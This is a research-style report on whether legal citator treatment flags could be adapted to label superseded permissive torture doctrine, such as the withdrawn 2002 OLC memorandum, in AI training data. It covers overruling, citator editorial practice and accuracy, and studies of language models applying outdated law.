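# Citator treatment flags as a model for labelling superseded torture doctrine in AI training data

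## Overruled law, citators and training corpora

A citator is a service that lists the later authorities citing a legal text and reports how they treated it. American lawyers mostly use Shepard's and KeyCite, and they check one before relying on a decision because a published decision may no longer have legal force. The service summarizes a text's later history with a treatment flag, a symbol shown on the text. A red flag, for instance, means the text is no longer good law on at least one point.

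Large language models learn from huge collections of text, including court opinions, statutes and government memoranda. The copies usually lack the flags that citators use to mark a document's legal status. Some are permissive torture texts, which are legal or scholarly arguments that torture, or coercion close to it, is lawful or excusable in some circumstances. One is a 2002 memorandum from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the part of the US Justice Department whose opinions guide the executive branch. OLC has since withdrawn it. A developer could adapt the citator flag by attaching a treatment label to such a document, an annotation that gives its legal status.

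### How a legal text loses its force

The text of an opinion does not change when a court overrules it. The overruling appears in another opinion, often written decades later and about a different dispute.

*Plessy v. Ferguson* is the standard American example of overruled law. Homer Plessy sat in a railroad car reserved for white passengers to test the Louisiana law that segregated it, and in 1896 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to one. The majority held that states could provide "separate but equal" facilities for different races, according to the National Constitution Center's *Plessy's place in the list of Supreme Court decisions*. In 1954 the Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, on segregated schools. Chief Justice Earl Warren cited a finding that segregation backed by law holds back the development of Black children, and then wrote, "Any language in Plessy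 v. Ferguson contrary to this finding is rejected" (transcript accompanying the National Archives' *Brown v. Board of Education (1954)*). The *Plessy* opinion itself contains no notice of this rejection, so someone who reads it alone sees only a Supreme Court ruling.

Sources also differ on which case overruled *Plessy*. The National Archives' introduction describes *Brown* as overruling the "separate but equal" principle, but Warren confined his conclusion to "the field of public education", and *Plessy* was about trains. The US Government Publishing Office's table *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) credits *Brown* with expressly overruling two school cases, of 1899 and 1927. It lists *Plessy* two entries further down, under *Gayle v. Browder*, a 1956 decision on segregated buses, and without the asterisk that marks an express overruling. The table warns that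 an overruling sometimes "must be deduced from the principles of related cases" and that any list will therefore reflect differences of opinion. Even for an overruling this famous, anyone labelling *Plessy* has to choose which list to follow, and that choice determines the date and the responsible case.

Before relying on a case, lawyers must find out whether it has been "reversed, overruled, superseded, or withdrawn", according to Virginia CLE's *Updating Current Authority* (2017), a research guide for practitioners. These terms are not interchangeable. A court overrules a decision when it declares, in a later and separate case, that the decision should no longer be followed as binding precedent. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses this working definition for a collection of 236 Supreme Court overrulings. The court must have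 the power to overrule the decision, so a trial judge cannot overrule the Supreme Court. A higher court reverses a decision when it undoes the result on appeal in the same case.

A text is superseded when a later text on the same question replaces it. In German tenancy law, for example, a tenant objecting to a termination notice had to do so in writing, with a handwritten signature, until the end of 2024. Since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. The old wording was never wrong, and it still governs an objection sent in 2023. A text is withdrawn when the body that issued it cancels it, whether or not that body gives reasons or issues a replacement.

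A court can also distinguish an older decision, which means leaving it standing but declining to apply it because the facts or the law differ in some way that matters. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the Supreme Court can distinguish or limit a precedent to avoid deciding whether to overrule it. A precedent distinguished often enough may have little practical use left, even though no court has overruled it. Zhang and colleagues excluded such cases from their collection because they wanted only clear ones.

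All of this applies only to texts that had binding force to begin with. A court must follow binding authority. Under vertical *stare decisis* (Latin for standing by things decided), a lower court has to follow the higher courts of its own jurisdiction. Under horizontal *stare decisis*, a court follows its own earlier decisions unless it finds exceptional reason not to. Persuasive authority is everything else that a judge may consider but is free to reject, such as a foreign judgment, a decision from a neighbouring state or a professor's article. An article's status never changes, because it never bound anyone and so cannot be overruled.

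### The lawyer and the model

A citator links a legal text to later material that bears on it. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* quotes Kent Olson, who wrote the handbook *Principles of Legal Research*, on a citator's three functions: tracing a case's own history through the courts, showing whether later cases have overruled or weakened it, and leading the researcher to other material. Citators also cover statutes, showing whether a legislature has amended or repealed a provision and whether a court has found it unconstitutional.

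When a careful lawyer sees a flag, she reads the later case to find out which point it affected. DocMcKee's *Legal Research*, an open textbook, notes that the later court may have overruled the decision on a different issue, which leaves the point she needs intact. A University of San Diego handout warns that flags help to find weaknesses but "don't do the analysis for you". A missing mark in a training corpus means only that nobody has checked the document, whereas a case without a flag on KeyCite is still good law, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Understanding KeyCite and Shepard's Symbols on Westlaw and Lexis*.

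Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, takes no account of whether a text is still law. Developers gather a corpus, cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the actual next tokens would have received a higher probability. The developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. When training reaches the sentence in which the *Plessy* majority upheld the Louisiana statute, the correct prediction is the next token of the opinion, whether or not the decision is still law.

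Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually works by the same kind of adjustment, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. Developers use it to shape how the model responds. Metadata are data about a document, such as its title, court and date, and open legal corpora keep some of them. They are stored alongside the text and affect what the model learns only if a developer adds them to the tokens it reads or uses them to select documents.

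The corpus also contains *Brown*, along with many textbooks, articles and encyclopaedia entries that report that *Plessy* is no longer good law. For a famous case, such corrections probably outnumber the original many times over. For an obscure one, the only correction may be a later opinion that mentions the case once in the middle of a long paragraph. It is unclear whether a model trained on both documents will use the later one when asked about the earlier one.

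Two relevant studies from 2026 found opposite errors. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German provisions that the legislature had changed after the training cutoffs of two models; the tenant's email is one of their examples. Without retrieval, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%, although many of the questions allow only a yes or a no. Neither model received full marks for legal reasoning on any question. Claude declined to answer 22 times and ChatGPT never did, but in most cases the models confidently applied the superseded rule. The researchers then added a retrieval step, in which software reads the date of the events from the question, discards every version of the law not in force on that date, and gives the model the remaining provisions. Correct outcomes rose to between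 83% and 87%.

That second arrangement resembles a lawyer using a citator, since the system checks a record of legal status when a question comes up. But it corrected the models' ignorance of amendments that took effect after they were trained. A memorandum withdrawn more than twenty years ago presents a different problem, because its withdrawal came before the training.

In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Many disputes in those years still fell under the old law because the events took place before the change. The researchers gave nine models the facts and claims and asked which provisions governed, and in which version. On a measure of correctly matched provisions and versions, every model scored above 0.70 where the new code applied and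 below 0.25 where the older statutes did. Between 69% and 94% of the weighted errors, depending on the model, came from citing the new code in an old-law case. Yet the same models were 88% to 100% accurate when shown a single provision and asked whether it came from the code or its predecessor. Adding hints about temporal law to the prompt helped considerably in some cases. Gemini-3.1-Pro rose from under 0.15 on old-law cases to about 0.5 with the weaker of two hints, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved but stayed below 0.16.

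Huang and colleagues' evidence suggests that, once both versions of a law are in the training data, models are more likely to overlook old law that still governs than to treat superseded law as current. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not reliably use it. This weakens the argument that treatment labels are needed because models lack facts about legal status, but not the argument that they are needed because nothing firmly ties those facts to the text they concern. Both studies deal with statutes, though, where a new version replaces the old one on the same point and an official date separates them. Court opinions and memoranda are superseded less clearly, as *Plessy* shows, and Prior and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to systems built on precedent.

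### The prohibition of torture

The central text is the Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1984 and which entered into force on 26 June 1987, after twenty states had ratified it. Article 1 defines torture for the purposes of the treaty. The definition has four parts:

- an act inflicts "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental";
- the person responsible inflicts it intentionally;
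- the purpose is one such as obtaining information or a confession, punishment, intimidation, coercion or discrimination;
- a public official, or someone acting in an official capacity, inflicts it, instigates it, or consents or acquiesces.

Pain that arises only from lawful sanctions falls outside.

Under Article 2(2) of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever" may be "invoked as a justification of torture". This covers war, the threat of war, internal political instability and any other public emergency. Article 2(3) also rules out superior orders as a justification.

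Lawyers call a prohibition of this kind absolute and non-derogable, meaning that no state may suspend it, even in an emergency that would allow it to suspend other rights. In *General Comment No. 2* (2007), the Committee Against Torture, the expert body that monitors the treaty, lists terrorist threats and violent crime among the circumstances that cannot justify torture. It says the ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment is equally non-derogable. It also holds that the prohibition of torture has become customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaty.

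Under such a rule, a writer who wants to permit torture can grant that an act is torture and argue for an exception or excuse, such as necessity or a president's wartime powers. Article 2(2) is aimed at this argument. Or he can narrow the definition so that the act no longer counts as torture. This is harder to spot, because the text may open by condemning torture in the strongest terms. *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), the Justice Department opinion that replaced the OLC memorandum of 2002, makes clear that the earlier memorandum contained both moves. The 2002 memorandum confined severe physical pain to the intensity that accompanies organ failure or death, and it also discussed presidential power and possible defences for interrogators.

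A text with a narrower definition of torture is not always permissive in this sense. When the United States ratified the Convention in 1994, it attached a formal understanding that torture requires specific intent and that mental suffering means prolonged mental harm from certain listed causes. That understanding shaped the federal statute and is still part of American law. The Committee warns that serious gaps between domestic definitions and the treaty's can open loopholes for impunity. A text can therefore state one body of law correctly but be hard to reconcile with another, so a label has to specify which law it refers to. A trial record or history is also not permissive merely because it describes torture.

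### Two questions about a treatment label

Whether citator flags can be adapted to training data is partly a practical question, and experiments can settle much of it. Someone has to determine the status of a great many texts at a tolerable cost and with few errors, attach labels that survive corpus processing, and train a model so that the labels change how it uses the texts.

Even if all of this worked, a "withdrawn" label would show only that an office cancelled a document, not that torture is forbidden. A permissive article or judgment that nobody ever overruled would carry no warning at all. *Plessy* had a similarly clean record for half a century. A lawyer who looked it up in 1953 would have found a precedent still in force, with at most a note of caution, because in *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) the Court had expressly put off deciding whether *Plessy* applied to public education.

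## How Shepard's and KeyCite produce a treatment flag

A lawyer who checked *Plessy* in 1953 would have used the printed volumes of Shepard's, a service Frank Shepard started in 1873. According to LexisNexis, which now owns it, his original idea was to put adhesive notes about later decisions in the margins of the printed case. KeyCite, the citator of the Westlaw database, followed in 1997. Chris Fenne, a reference attorney at the company in those years, recalls in Legal Current's *Thomson Reuters Celebrates 150 Years* that checking a case before KeyCite meant going through bound volumes and their supplements, and that even the online services required four steps.

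Shepard's early notes were pasted onto the page and stayed with it. A modern flag appears beside the opinion on screen, but the publisher keeps the record behind it in a separate database, so copies of the opinion don't include the flag.

### What editors do with a new decision

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized a constitutional right to abortion. For a citator, an overruling like this starts as one of many citations in a long opinion.

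LexisNexis collects opinions from about 1,200 sources. Its *Case Law & Shepard's Editorial Process* (2013) lists 29 steps and reports that opinions arrive from the courts every 15 minutes. Software finds the citations in each new opinion and pairs the opinion with every case it cites. Someone then has to classify each pair, called a citing relationship. Editors also use software to look for typing errors and wrong case names. A mistyped volume number could attach a treatment to the wrong case.

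An attorney-editor then reads the opinion and records its effects under two headings. One is direct history, which covers what happened to the same lawsuit as it moved through the courts. *Dobbs* reversed an earlier decision in the same dispute by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, so the reversal goes into that decision's direct history. These histories can be complicated. LLRX's *Keycite Review* (1999) describes the entry for a Louisiana case in which the appeals court partly affirmed and partly reversed the trial court, then a year later refused a rehearing but supplemented its own opinion.

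*Roe* and *Dobbs* were separate lawsuits with different parties, so *Dobbs*'s overruling of *Roe* counts as treatment by another case, which KeyCite calls a "negative citing reference". The editor chooses a phrase for the relationship, such as "overruled by", "criticized by", "distinguished by" or "followed by". This usually takes more judgment than recording direct history, because an appeals court announces whether it affirms or reverses, whereas a court that has lost confidence in an older case may say so indirectly or in a footnote. In *Yellow Flag Fever*, a study of how citators describe negative treatment, Kirschenfeld (2016) suspected that the services agree more often about direct history than about treatment by other cases, but he did not test this.

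Both publishers say that people make these decisions. Sara Johnson, a KeyCite editor, argues in Thomson Reuters' promotional video *Your Efficiency is Our Priority* that the work needs a human because courts do not always phrase the same thing the same way. Outsiders have little means of checking her account. Kirschenfeld mentions an earlier researcher who assumed, from a general impression of the data, that an algorithm probably produced or applied KeyCite's phrases. LexisNexis told an interviewer that its staff had handled over 428,000 cases that year, more than a thousand a day.

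The flag also appears after the text of the opinion. When the Supreme Court ruled on the Affordable Care Act in 2012, Westlaw had the opinion online in less than a minute, according to Legal Current, and its editors added the direct history during the day.

### Tying a treatment to a point of law

Most decisions settle several questions, and a later court may reject the answer to only one. Editors therefore separate the points of law in an opinion by writing headnotes, each a short statement of one point. According to Hall's *The Westlaw editorial process for case law*, they do this after the KeyCite analyst has recorded the direct history. Other editors then file the headnotes under Key Numbers, Westlaw's index of legal topics.

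Once a case has headnotes, a treatment can refer to one of them. On Westlaw, a Headnotes column beside each negative treatment shows which parts of the case the later court discussed, and Thomson Reuters warns law students not to skip it. Shepard's users can limit a report to citations that concern one headnote.

West and LexisNexis editors write separate headnotes for the same opinions, so the number of points a case contains depends on who divides it up. LexisNexis called the job of linking Shepard's entries to West's headnotes "increasingly complex and difficult" in a statement that the law librarians' blog Out of the Jungle (2005) reproduced. A developer who wanted treatment labels for individual arguments would first have to decide where each argument begins and ends.

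### From many relationships to one symbol

Thousands of documents may cite a well-known case, and the citator must reduce their treatment of it to one symbol. KeyCite bases its red or yellow flag on the most negative treatment, according to a Thomson Reuters product brochure. It names that treatment next to the flag ("Overruled by", for example) and links to the later document. Shepard's similarly links to the citing reference that, in LexisNexis's words, "most strongly influenced" the signal.

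If the services rank every relationship by severity, the most severe one sets the colour, so a single overruling outweighs any number of approvals. This suits lawyers, for whom missing an overruling is worse than reading an unnecessary case. But the colour doesn't show how many courts agreed, or which ones. Under Shepard's definition of "criticized by", which Kirschenfeld quotes, the criticizing court may have no authority to affect the older case's value as precedent, so criticism from a trial judge in another state can produce a yellow triangle.

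The table compares the two scales. The Shepard's definitions come mainly from Hay, who writes for LexisNexis, and the KeyCite ones from Thomson Reuters' *About KeyCite Status Flags* and *What is a citator?*. A dash means the publisher lists no separate symbol.

| Situation | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Case has lost its force | Red stop sign: strong negative history or treatment, such as a reversal or overruling | Red flag: no longer good law on at least one point |
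| Case overruled in part | The same red stop sign | Red-striped flag: no longer good law on at least one identified point |
| Validity in question | Orange Q: a later authority questions its validity because of intervening circumstances | – |
| Case rests on overruled authority | At Risk indicator | Orange Overruling Risk icon |
| Case weakened | Yellow triangle: history or treatment that may have a significant negative impact, such as "limited" or "criticized" | Yellow flag: some negative history, but no reversal or overruling |
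| Case on appeal | – | Blue-striped flag: appeal to a US Court of Appeals or the Supreme Court |
| Approval | Green diamond with a plus sign: positive history or treatment, such as "affirmed" or "followed" | – |
| Neutral discussion | Blue A: treatment neither positive nor negative, such as "explained" | – |
| Other information | Blue I: citing references without a specific treatment | Blue H: some history. Green C: citing references, but no direct history and no negative references |
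| Statutes | Red exclamation mark: strong negative treatment, such as a ruling that a section is unconstitutional | Red flag: recently amended, repealed or superseded, or held unconstitutional or overridden by higher law, in whole or in part |

Some of these symbols look alike but mean different things. A green diamond on Shepard's means a later court followed or affirmed the case. A green C on KeyCite means only that later documents cite the case and none does so negatively. Thomson Reuters nevertheless tells lawyers they can cite such a case "with confidence". The difference is larger for statutes, because a recent amendment is enough for a red flag on KeyCite, even though the amended statute may be valid. A developer who labelled every red-flagged document "do not rely on this" would mislabel a good deal of current legislation.

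The phrases behind the symbols also differ between the two services. Shepard's has a fixed vocabulary and assigns each phrase to a signal. Kirschenfeld found that KeyCite's guide did not define its phrases, so he wrote his own definitions for seven of them with the help of two dictionaries. He concluded that "rejected by", "declined to follow by" and "disagreed with by" on KeyCite meant the same as "criticized by" on Shepard's. In other cases the colours differ. The University of Illinois' *Introduction to Online Legal Research (Westlaw and Lexis)* shows two cases, *Masterson* and *Wood*, with a stop sign on Shepard's and only a yellow flag on KeyCite, and attributes the difference to the "interpretation and whim of human editors".

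LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal vs. Westlaw KeyCite* (2026) compares the two services on a larger sample. In June 2026 the company searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in the years 2004 to 2024 and took the first 1,000 cases that both databases contained. KeyCite had no flag on 77.3% of them, a yellow flag on 20.3% and a red one on 2.4%. Shepard's had a blue signal on 47.6%, green on 24.5%, yellow on 23.2%, red on 2.6%, orange on 0.8% and no signal on 1.3%. LexisNexis presents this as a point in favour of its own product, and a single search on the law of evidence is a narrow sample. KeyCite marked 24 cases red and Shepard's marked 26, but these were not necessarily the same cases. The unflagged cases matter most for training data, because if a developer copied KeyCite's flags into a corpus, most of the cases that editors had checked would look the same as documents that nobody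 had checked.

A yellow flag can be just as ambiguous. Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite flags and icons for cases*, a guide to the Canadian service, explains that a yellow flag also appears when a new treatment has come in and no editor has analysed it yet. Readers therefore can't tell from the flag alone whether the case has been weakened or the new treatment hasn't been read.

### What one symbol loses

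Besides its ruling on abortion, *Roe* made several procedural holdings, including that a defendant in a pending criminal case may not separately challenge the state law behind the prosecution. Above the Law's *Move Over Red Flag! Westlaw Introducing New KeyCite Marker* pointed out in 2022 that *Dobbs* did not overrule this holding. Lawyers can therefore still cite *Roe* for the procedural point, though not for a constitutional right to abortion.

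A solid red flag makes the two holdings look equally invalid. The flag is correct by its own definition, but it does not identify the point that failed, and it would look the same if an appeals court had overturned the entire decision. This loss of information is common because, as LexisNexis says in its advertising, "rarely are cases overruled on every point of law at once".

Thomson Reuters introduced the red-striped flag in 2022 for such cases. It links to the passage about the overruled point, and a product manager told Legal Current that researchers could now rely on the rest of a case "without the stigma of a solid red flag". Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, inferred from the company's explanation that *Roe* would probably get stripes, and he found it odd that the most famous overruled case of the decade would not get a standard red flag. His unease is understandable,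 because nearly everyone who looks up *Roe* wants to know about one of its holdings, even though stripes describe the case as a whole more accurately.

A symbol can also understate the damage to a case. A later opinion cites *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal appeals decision, as overruled "on other grounds" by *Manders v. Lee* (2003), meaning on a different point from the one under discussion. When Kirschenfeld collected his data in early 2015, both services showed only yellow for *Mulhall*, and both gave as the reason another opinion that had merely criticized it or declined to follow it. He learned of the overruling from a third citator. This example doesn't show how often editors miss an overruling, but because the symbol reflects the most severe treatment they record, a single miss can give the whole document the wrong colour.

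The 2002 OLC memorandum makes several separate arguments, and a single mark on its first page would apply to all of them without indicating what was wrong with any.

### Cases that rest on overruled authority

Suppose a federal court struck down a state abortion restriction in 1985, citing only *Roe* as authority. *Dobbs* does not mention that decision, and perhaps no court ever will. Its record would then show no negative treatment, even though *Dobbs* removed its legal basis.

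Both services now try to catch such cases by inference. The citator needs three facts:

- the 1985 decision relied on *Roe*;
- it did so for a particular point of law;
- a later court overruled *Roe* on that same point.

Where all three hold, KeyCite adds its orange Overruling Risk icon, and Shepard's has a similar At Risk indicator. Because of the second condition, a case that cited *Roe* only for its procedural holding should get no icon, which again requires records that separate one point of law from another. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk*, the icon also appears inside the opinion, next to the paragraphs most at risk, which are enclosed in orange brackets. Of all the citator's marks, these brackets are the closest to what a long training document would need, because they show which sentences are in doubt.

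Thomson Reuters is inconsistent about how strong the inference is. Its *Be confident your case is built on good law* says the icon means that a case "may have implicit negative treatment", whereas its *KeyCite status flags* says "Your case is overruled". The cautious wording is better, because no court has overruled the 1985 judgment, which might survive on another ground, such as a provision of the state's own constitution.

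According to a 2022 Westlaw guide, the Overruling Risk warning appears in only two Westlaw products and the striped flag in only one, so two lawyers with different subscriptions could look up the same case on the same day and see different symbols.

The inference would be useful for permissive torture texts because later documents can repeat an argument from a withdrawn memorandum, and labelling only the memorandum would leave those documents unmarked.

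### Memoranda, foreign judgments and articles

Citators developed around American court decisions, but many of the texts relevant to this report are other kinds of documents. A document can appear in a citator as a citing source in another text's record, or it can have its own record and perhaps its own flag.

It is unclear whether these flags cover OLC opinions. According to Widener University, KeyCite defines its flags for cases, administrative decisions, statutes, regulations and patents, and an OLC opinion does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The office itself withdraws an opinion, usually through another memorandum; no higher court reverses it on appeal. A citator would register the withdrawal only if its editors read such memoranda as carefully as they read judgments.

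The nearest documented parallel is how Shepard's handles opinions of the Minnesota attorney general. Mitchell Hamline's *MAP Chapter 2.6* (2015), a guide to the state's legal sources, notes that Shepard's lists these opinions as citing references to cases, but that only selected opinions from 1902 to 1960 have their own entries. If OLC opinions are treated similarly, a memorandum could help explain a case's history even though nobody could look up the memorandum's own history. Coverage of one state's opinions is weak evidence of how a federal office's opinions are treated, so a developer would have to check the 2002 memorandum in each service by hand.

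Whether a foreign judgment has a treatment flag depends on the country. Thomson Reuters' *About WestCheck* describes KeyCite's case coverage as the whole of the National Reporter System, which publishes American decisions, plus more than a million unpublished cases. Canada has its own KeyCite, which flags Canadian judgments. A foreign ruling on torture may therefore have a flag at home and still look unmarked to an American researcher. Because each service has its own definitions, a red flag in Canada may not mean quite the same thing as one in the United States.

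Law review articles have citator records but hardly a treatment status. Shepard's has long had a separate citator for them called Law Review Citations, which University at Buffalo's *Citators* lists. University of North Texas' *Shepard's Citators*, an archived government library page, confirms that researchers could look up a law review article in Shepard's and could also find articles among the sources citing a case. KeyCite covers articles too, but its red and yellow flag definitions don't apply to them because no court can overrule an article.

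KeyCite flags on the cases an article cites can indirectly alert a reader to problems with the article. Thomson Reuters' *Find hidden weaknesses cited by your case with WestCheck Cited Decisions* describes a report that lists the cases an article relies on, with their KeyCite flags. If an article defended coercive interrogation by relying on an overruled judgment, the report would flag that judgment. It would show no flags for an article that argued from moral philosophy or from judgments still in force.

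### Other citators and the open alternative

Bloomberg Law sells a third commercial citator, BCite, which also summarises later treatment with coloured indicators, including a separate one for decisions superseded by statute. Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, which caught the overruling of *Mulhall*, used a simpler method. According to Kirschenfeld, the 2013 version searched opinions for the standard phrases courts use to note a case's later history, such as "overruled on other grounds", and copied the phrase, so no editor had to interpret anything. Its weakness was that it relied on a later court having already described the treatment in a standard phrase.

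Language models have made a more ambitious approach possible. The Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener, is building a citator whose code and data anyone can use. Open access matters more to a model developer than to a large law firm because publishers own the commercial flags.

*Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, May 2025) describes the method. A program called Eyecite locates each reference to an older case, including short forms such as "in *Miranda*". The system passes the six sentences before and after the reference to a language model and notes whether they come from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent, because a dissenting judge's statement that a precedent is no longer good law has no legal effect. The prompt includes a definition of "overruling", the names under which the older case may appear, and instructions to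 give reasons and a confidence rating.

The first trial covered only the simplest question, whether one Supreme Court opinion overruled another. It mixed 149 known overrulings with randomly chosen opinions to make about 1,000 records, and the better models did well enough for the project to continue. The remaining tasks Gao listed included tracing appeals and applying the rules about which court can overrule which. Both are basic parts of what Shepard's and KeyCite already record.

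Checking a citator's accuracy also requires a reliable set of correct answers. *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 30 volunteer law librarians, practising lawyers and court clerks had reviewed more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court cases, and close to 4,000 citations had a final treatment. At least two volunteers read each case, and a third resolves disagreements. The scheme covers only negative treatment and, like the commercial services, separates direct history from citing references.

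It also has two categories for doubt. "Ambiguous" is for citations on which even the experts could not agree, and "Unverifiable" is for those the model cannot classify with confidence or has classified without good evidence. The commercial scales have no direct equivalent. Lawyers can do without one because they will read the later case anyway, but nobody makes that check on a training label, so a category for doubt would be worth copying.

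Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) set out a plan to finish and launch the citator in 2026. As of July 2026, CourtListener still had no treatment flags, according to the software vendor Vaquill. A user could see that *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) cites *Chevron*, the long-standing precedent on deference to government agencies, but had to read *Loper Bright* to learn that it overruled *Chevron*. Commercial newcomers have moved faster. Midpage advertises an AI citator with just three signals (negative, caution and neutral), each with the reasoning and quotations behind it.

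## How accurate the flags are, and whether language models could assign them

A developer who copied citator flags into a corpus would copy their errors too. Paul Hellyer, a librarian at William & Mary Law School, measured those errors in a study published in 2018. He used Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite to look up 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had published in January 1984. He found 357 citing relationships that at least one of the three citators labelled negative. He then read the later opinions and judged for himself how each had treated the earlier case.

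All three citators flagged negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They assigned the same type of treatment in 40, or 11%, according to the passages quoted in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026). Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the relationships that Hellyer read as negative, and BCite missed or mislabelled more than two-thirds.

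Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, reports that the omissions involved unpublished opinions, which may cause lawyers less trouble than other errors. The citators were worse at identifying what a later court had done to a case. The Supreme Court later overruled four of the cases in Hellyer's data, and every citator described at least one of them as something other than overruled. One citator did so for three of them. Hellyer also found that such a mistake can carry over into other citing relationships.

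Hellyer allowed for disagreement about what a court meant by marking relationships as ambiguous where reasonable experts might differ. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) reused his data and had 329 relationships left after excluding the ambiguous ones, so he seems to have marked 28 as ambiguous. The citators marked none that way. Hellyer argued that if the other relationships were also just matters of opinion, as a publisher might claim, the flags would be too idiosyncratic to rely on.

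### What the sample leaves out

Hellyer's sample of 357 relationships includes only those that at least one citator had labelled negative. If a court undermined one of the 1984 decisions in a footnote and all three services missed it, the sample omits that footnote, and each service's true miss rate is higher than the study shows by an unknown amount.

Other comparisons suggest that the services do miss a good deal. In 2013 Susan Nevelow Mart, a law librarian with no product to sell, compared the citing cases that KeyCite and Shepard's returned for headnotes in 90 cases, and found an overlap of only 33%. Filevine, which cites her study, has a commercial interest in such findings because it launched a competing citator in September 2026. The head of that project made a smaller comparison, in which Westlaw returned 28 opinions and Lexis 13, with an overlap of about 41%, according to Legal Tech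 Monitor's *Filevine Takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

To find what every citator missed, someone has to read the citing opinions without starting from a citator's list. The Free Law Project's volunteers work this way, and by September 2025 they had moved from the Supreme Court to lower federal and state courts, according to Gao.

Hellyer's error rates also apply to relationships, whereas a training label would apply to a document. A flag reflects the most severe treatment on record, so the error rate for flags can differ widely from the error rate for relationships. Suppose later courts have overruled a case once and criticized it ten times. If the editors record the overruling but mistake three of the criticisms for something milder, three of the eleven relationships are wrong, but the flag is still red. If they record all ten criticisms correctly but miss the overruling, only one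 relationship is wrong, but the flag is yellow instead of red.

### Colours and phrases

Kirschenfeld's study includes a check of KeyCite's flags by Fastcase, where he had worked. Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 cases that the company's Bad Law Bot had marked as negative. KeyCite showed a red flag on 3,465 of them (91%), a yellow flag on 227 and no flag on 108. The bot relies on courts' standard phrases, so these cases were relatively easy to catch. KeyCite's flags look much better on such cases than they do in Hellyer's figures.

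Kirschenfeld then examined 116 of the yellow-flagged cases, excluding any with negative history in their own appeals. Shepard's gave 52 of these a red signal, 20 an orange and 37 a yellow, and listed no negative treatment for the other seven. This sample exaggerates how often the services disagree, because it includes only cases that one tool had marked as negative and KeyCite had flagged yellow. Even so, a developer who switched from KeyCite to Shepard's would have changed nearly half of these labels from yellow to red.

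For 31 of the 116 cases, Shepard's and KeyCite identified the same later opinion as the most damaging. They described it identically in 12 cases, always as "distinguished by", and almost identically in two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions in the remaining 17 cases and judged Shepard's description accurate in 11, KeyCite's in nine, and neither in two. In a separate sample of 19 cases, he judged Shepard's accurate in 14.

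*Brandenburger v. Thompson* was one of the 17. A later court had listed it among decisions that recognized an exception to the rules on legal fees, then noted that the Supreme Court had since rejected the exception. KeyCite described *Brandenburger* as "disagreed with by" the later court, which had only reported what the Supreme Court did. Shepard's used "questioned by", its phrase for a case weakened by intervening events, and Kirschenfeld thought this was right. In *Reed v. Reed* the services also differed on the flag. Shepard's had a red signal and "overruled in part by", which he judged accurate, while KeyCite had "declined to follow by" and no flag.

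Seventeen cases are too few to rank the services, as Kirschenfeld acknowledged. He also used his own definitions for KeyCite, and an earlier version of his article won a student competition that LexisNexis co-sponsored.

LexisNexis, which sells Shepard's, publishes much larger comparisons, but they measure how often a signal appears, not how often it is right. Besides its 2026 search on the law of evidence, LexisNexis examined 1,000 insurance and construction cases from 2003 to 2023. It reported that Shepard's provided some analysis for 96.2% of them and KeyCite for 17.9%.

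The same comparison gives a rough idea of how common invalid cases are. Shepard's marked 3.2% of the 1,000 cases as no longer good law, and KeyCite 3.5%. Red signals were slightly rarer in the 2026 search.

### What models remember about overrulings

If a language model could assign the labels, a developer wouldn't need the commercial flags. The cheapest method would be to ask the model about each case without giving it any sources. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested this on randomly chosen federal cases, with simple questions, such as whether a case existed, and harder ones, such as the year the Supreme Court overruled a precedent.

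Across all these questions, the models gave false answers between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. They were more accurate on newer and more prominent cases. They also tended to answer as if mistaken premises in a question were true, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The pooled rates don't show how often the models were wrong about overruling specifically, and the models are several generations old. But this pattern is bad for labelling, because models are least accurate on the obscure cases that most need a label.

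### Recognizing an overruling in the text

A model can also read the later opinion. LegalBench, a 2023 collection of legal tasks for language models, contains the simplest test of this. The model sees one sentence from an opinion and has to say whether it overrules an earlier case. Courts often use the word "overrule" when they do this, so many of the sentences are easy to classify. The legal technology company Paxton AI claimed 94% accuracy for its citator on 2,400 examples from a Stanford dataset, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton AI Launches ‘Citator’, Publishes Accuracy Scores* (2024). Demir and Canbaz object that the dataset supplies only one sentence from each case. A citator first has to find that sentence in a long opinion, and then work out which case it refers to.

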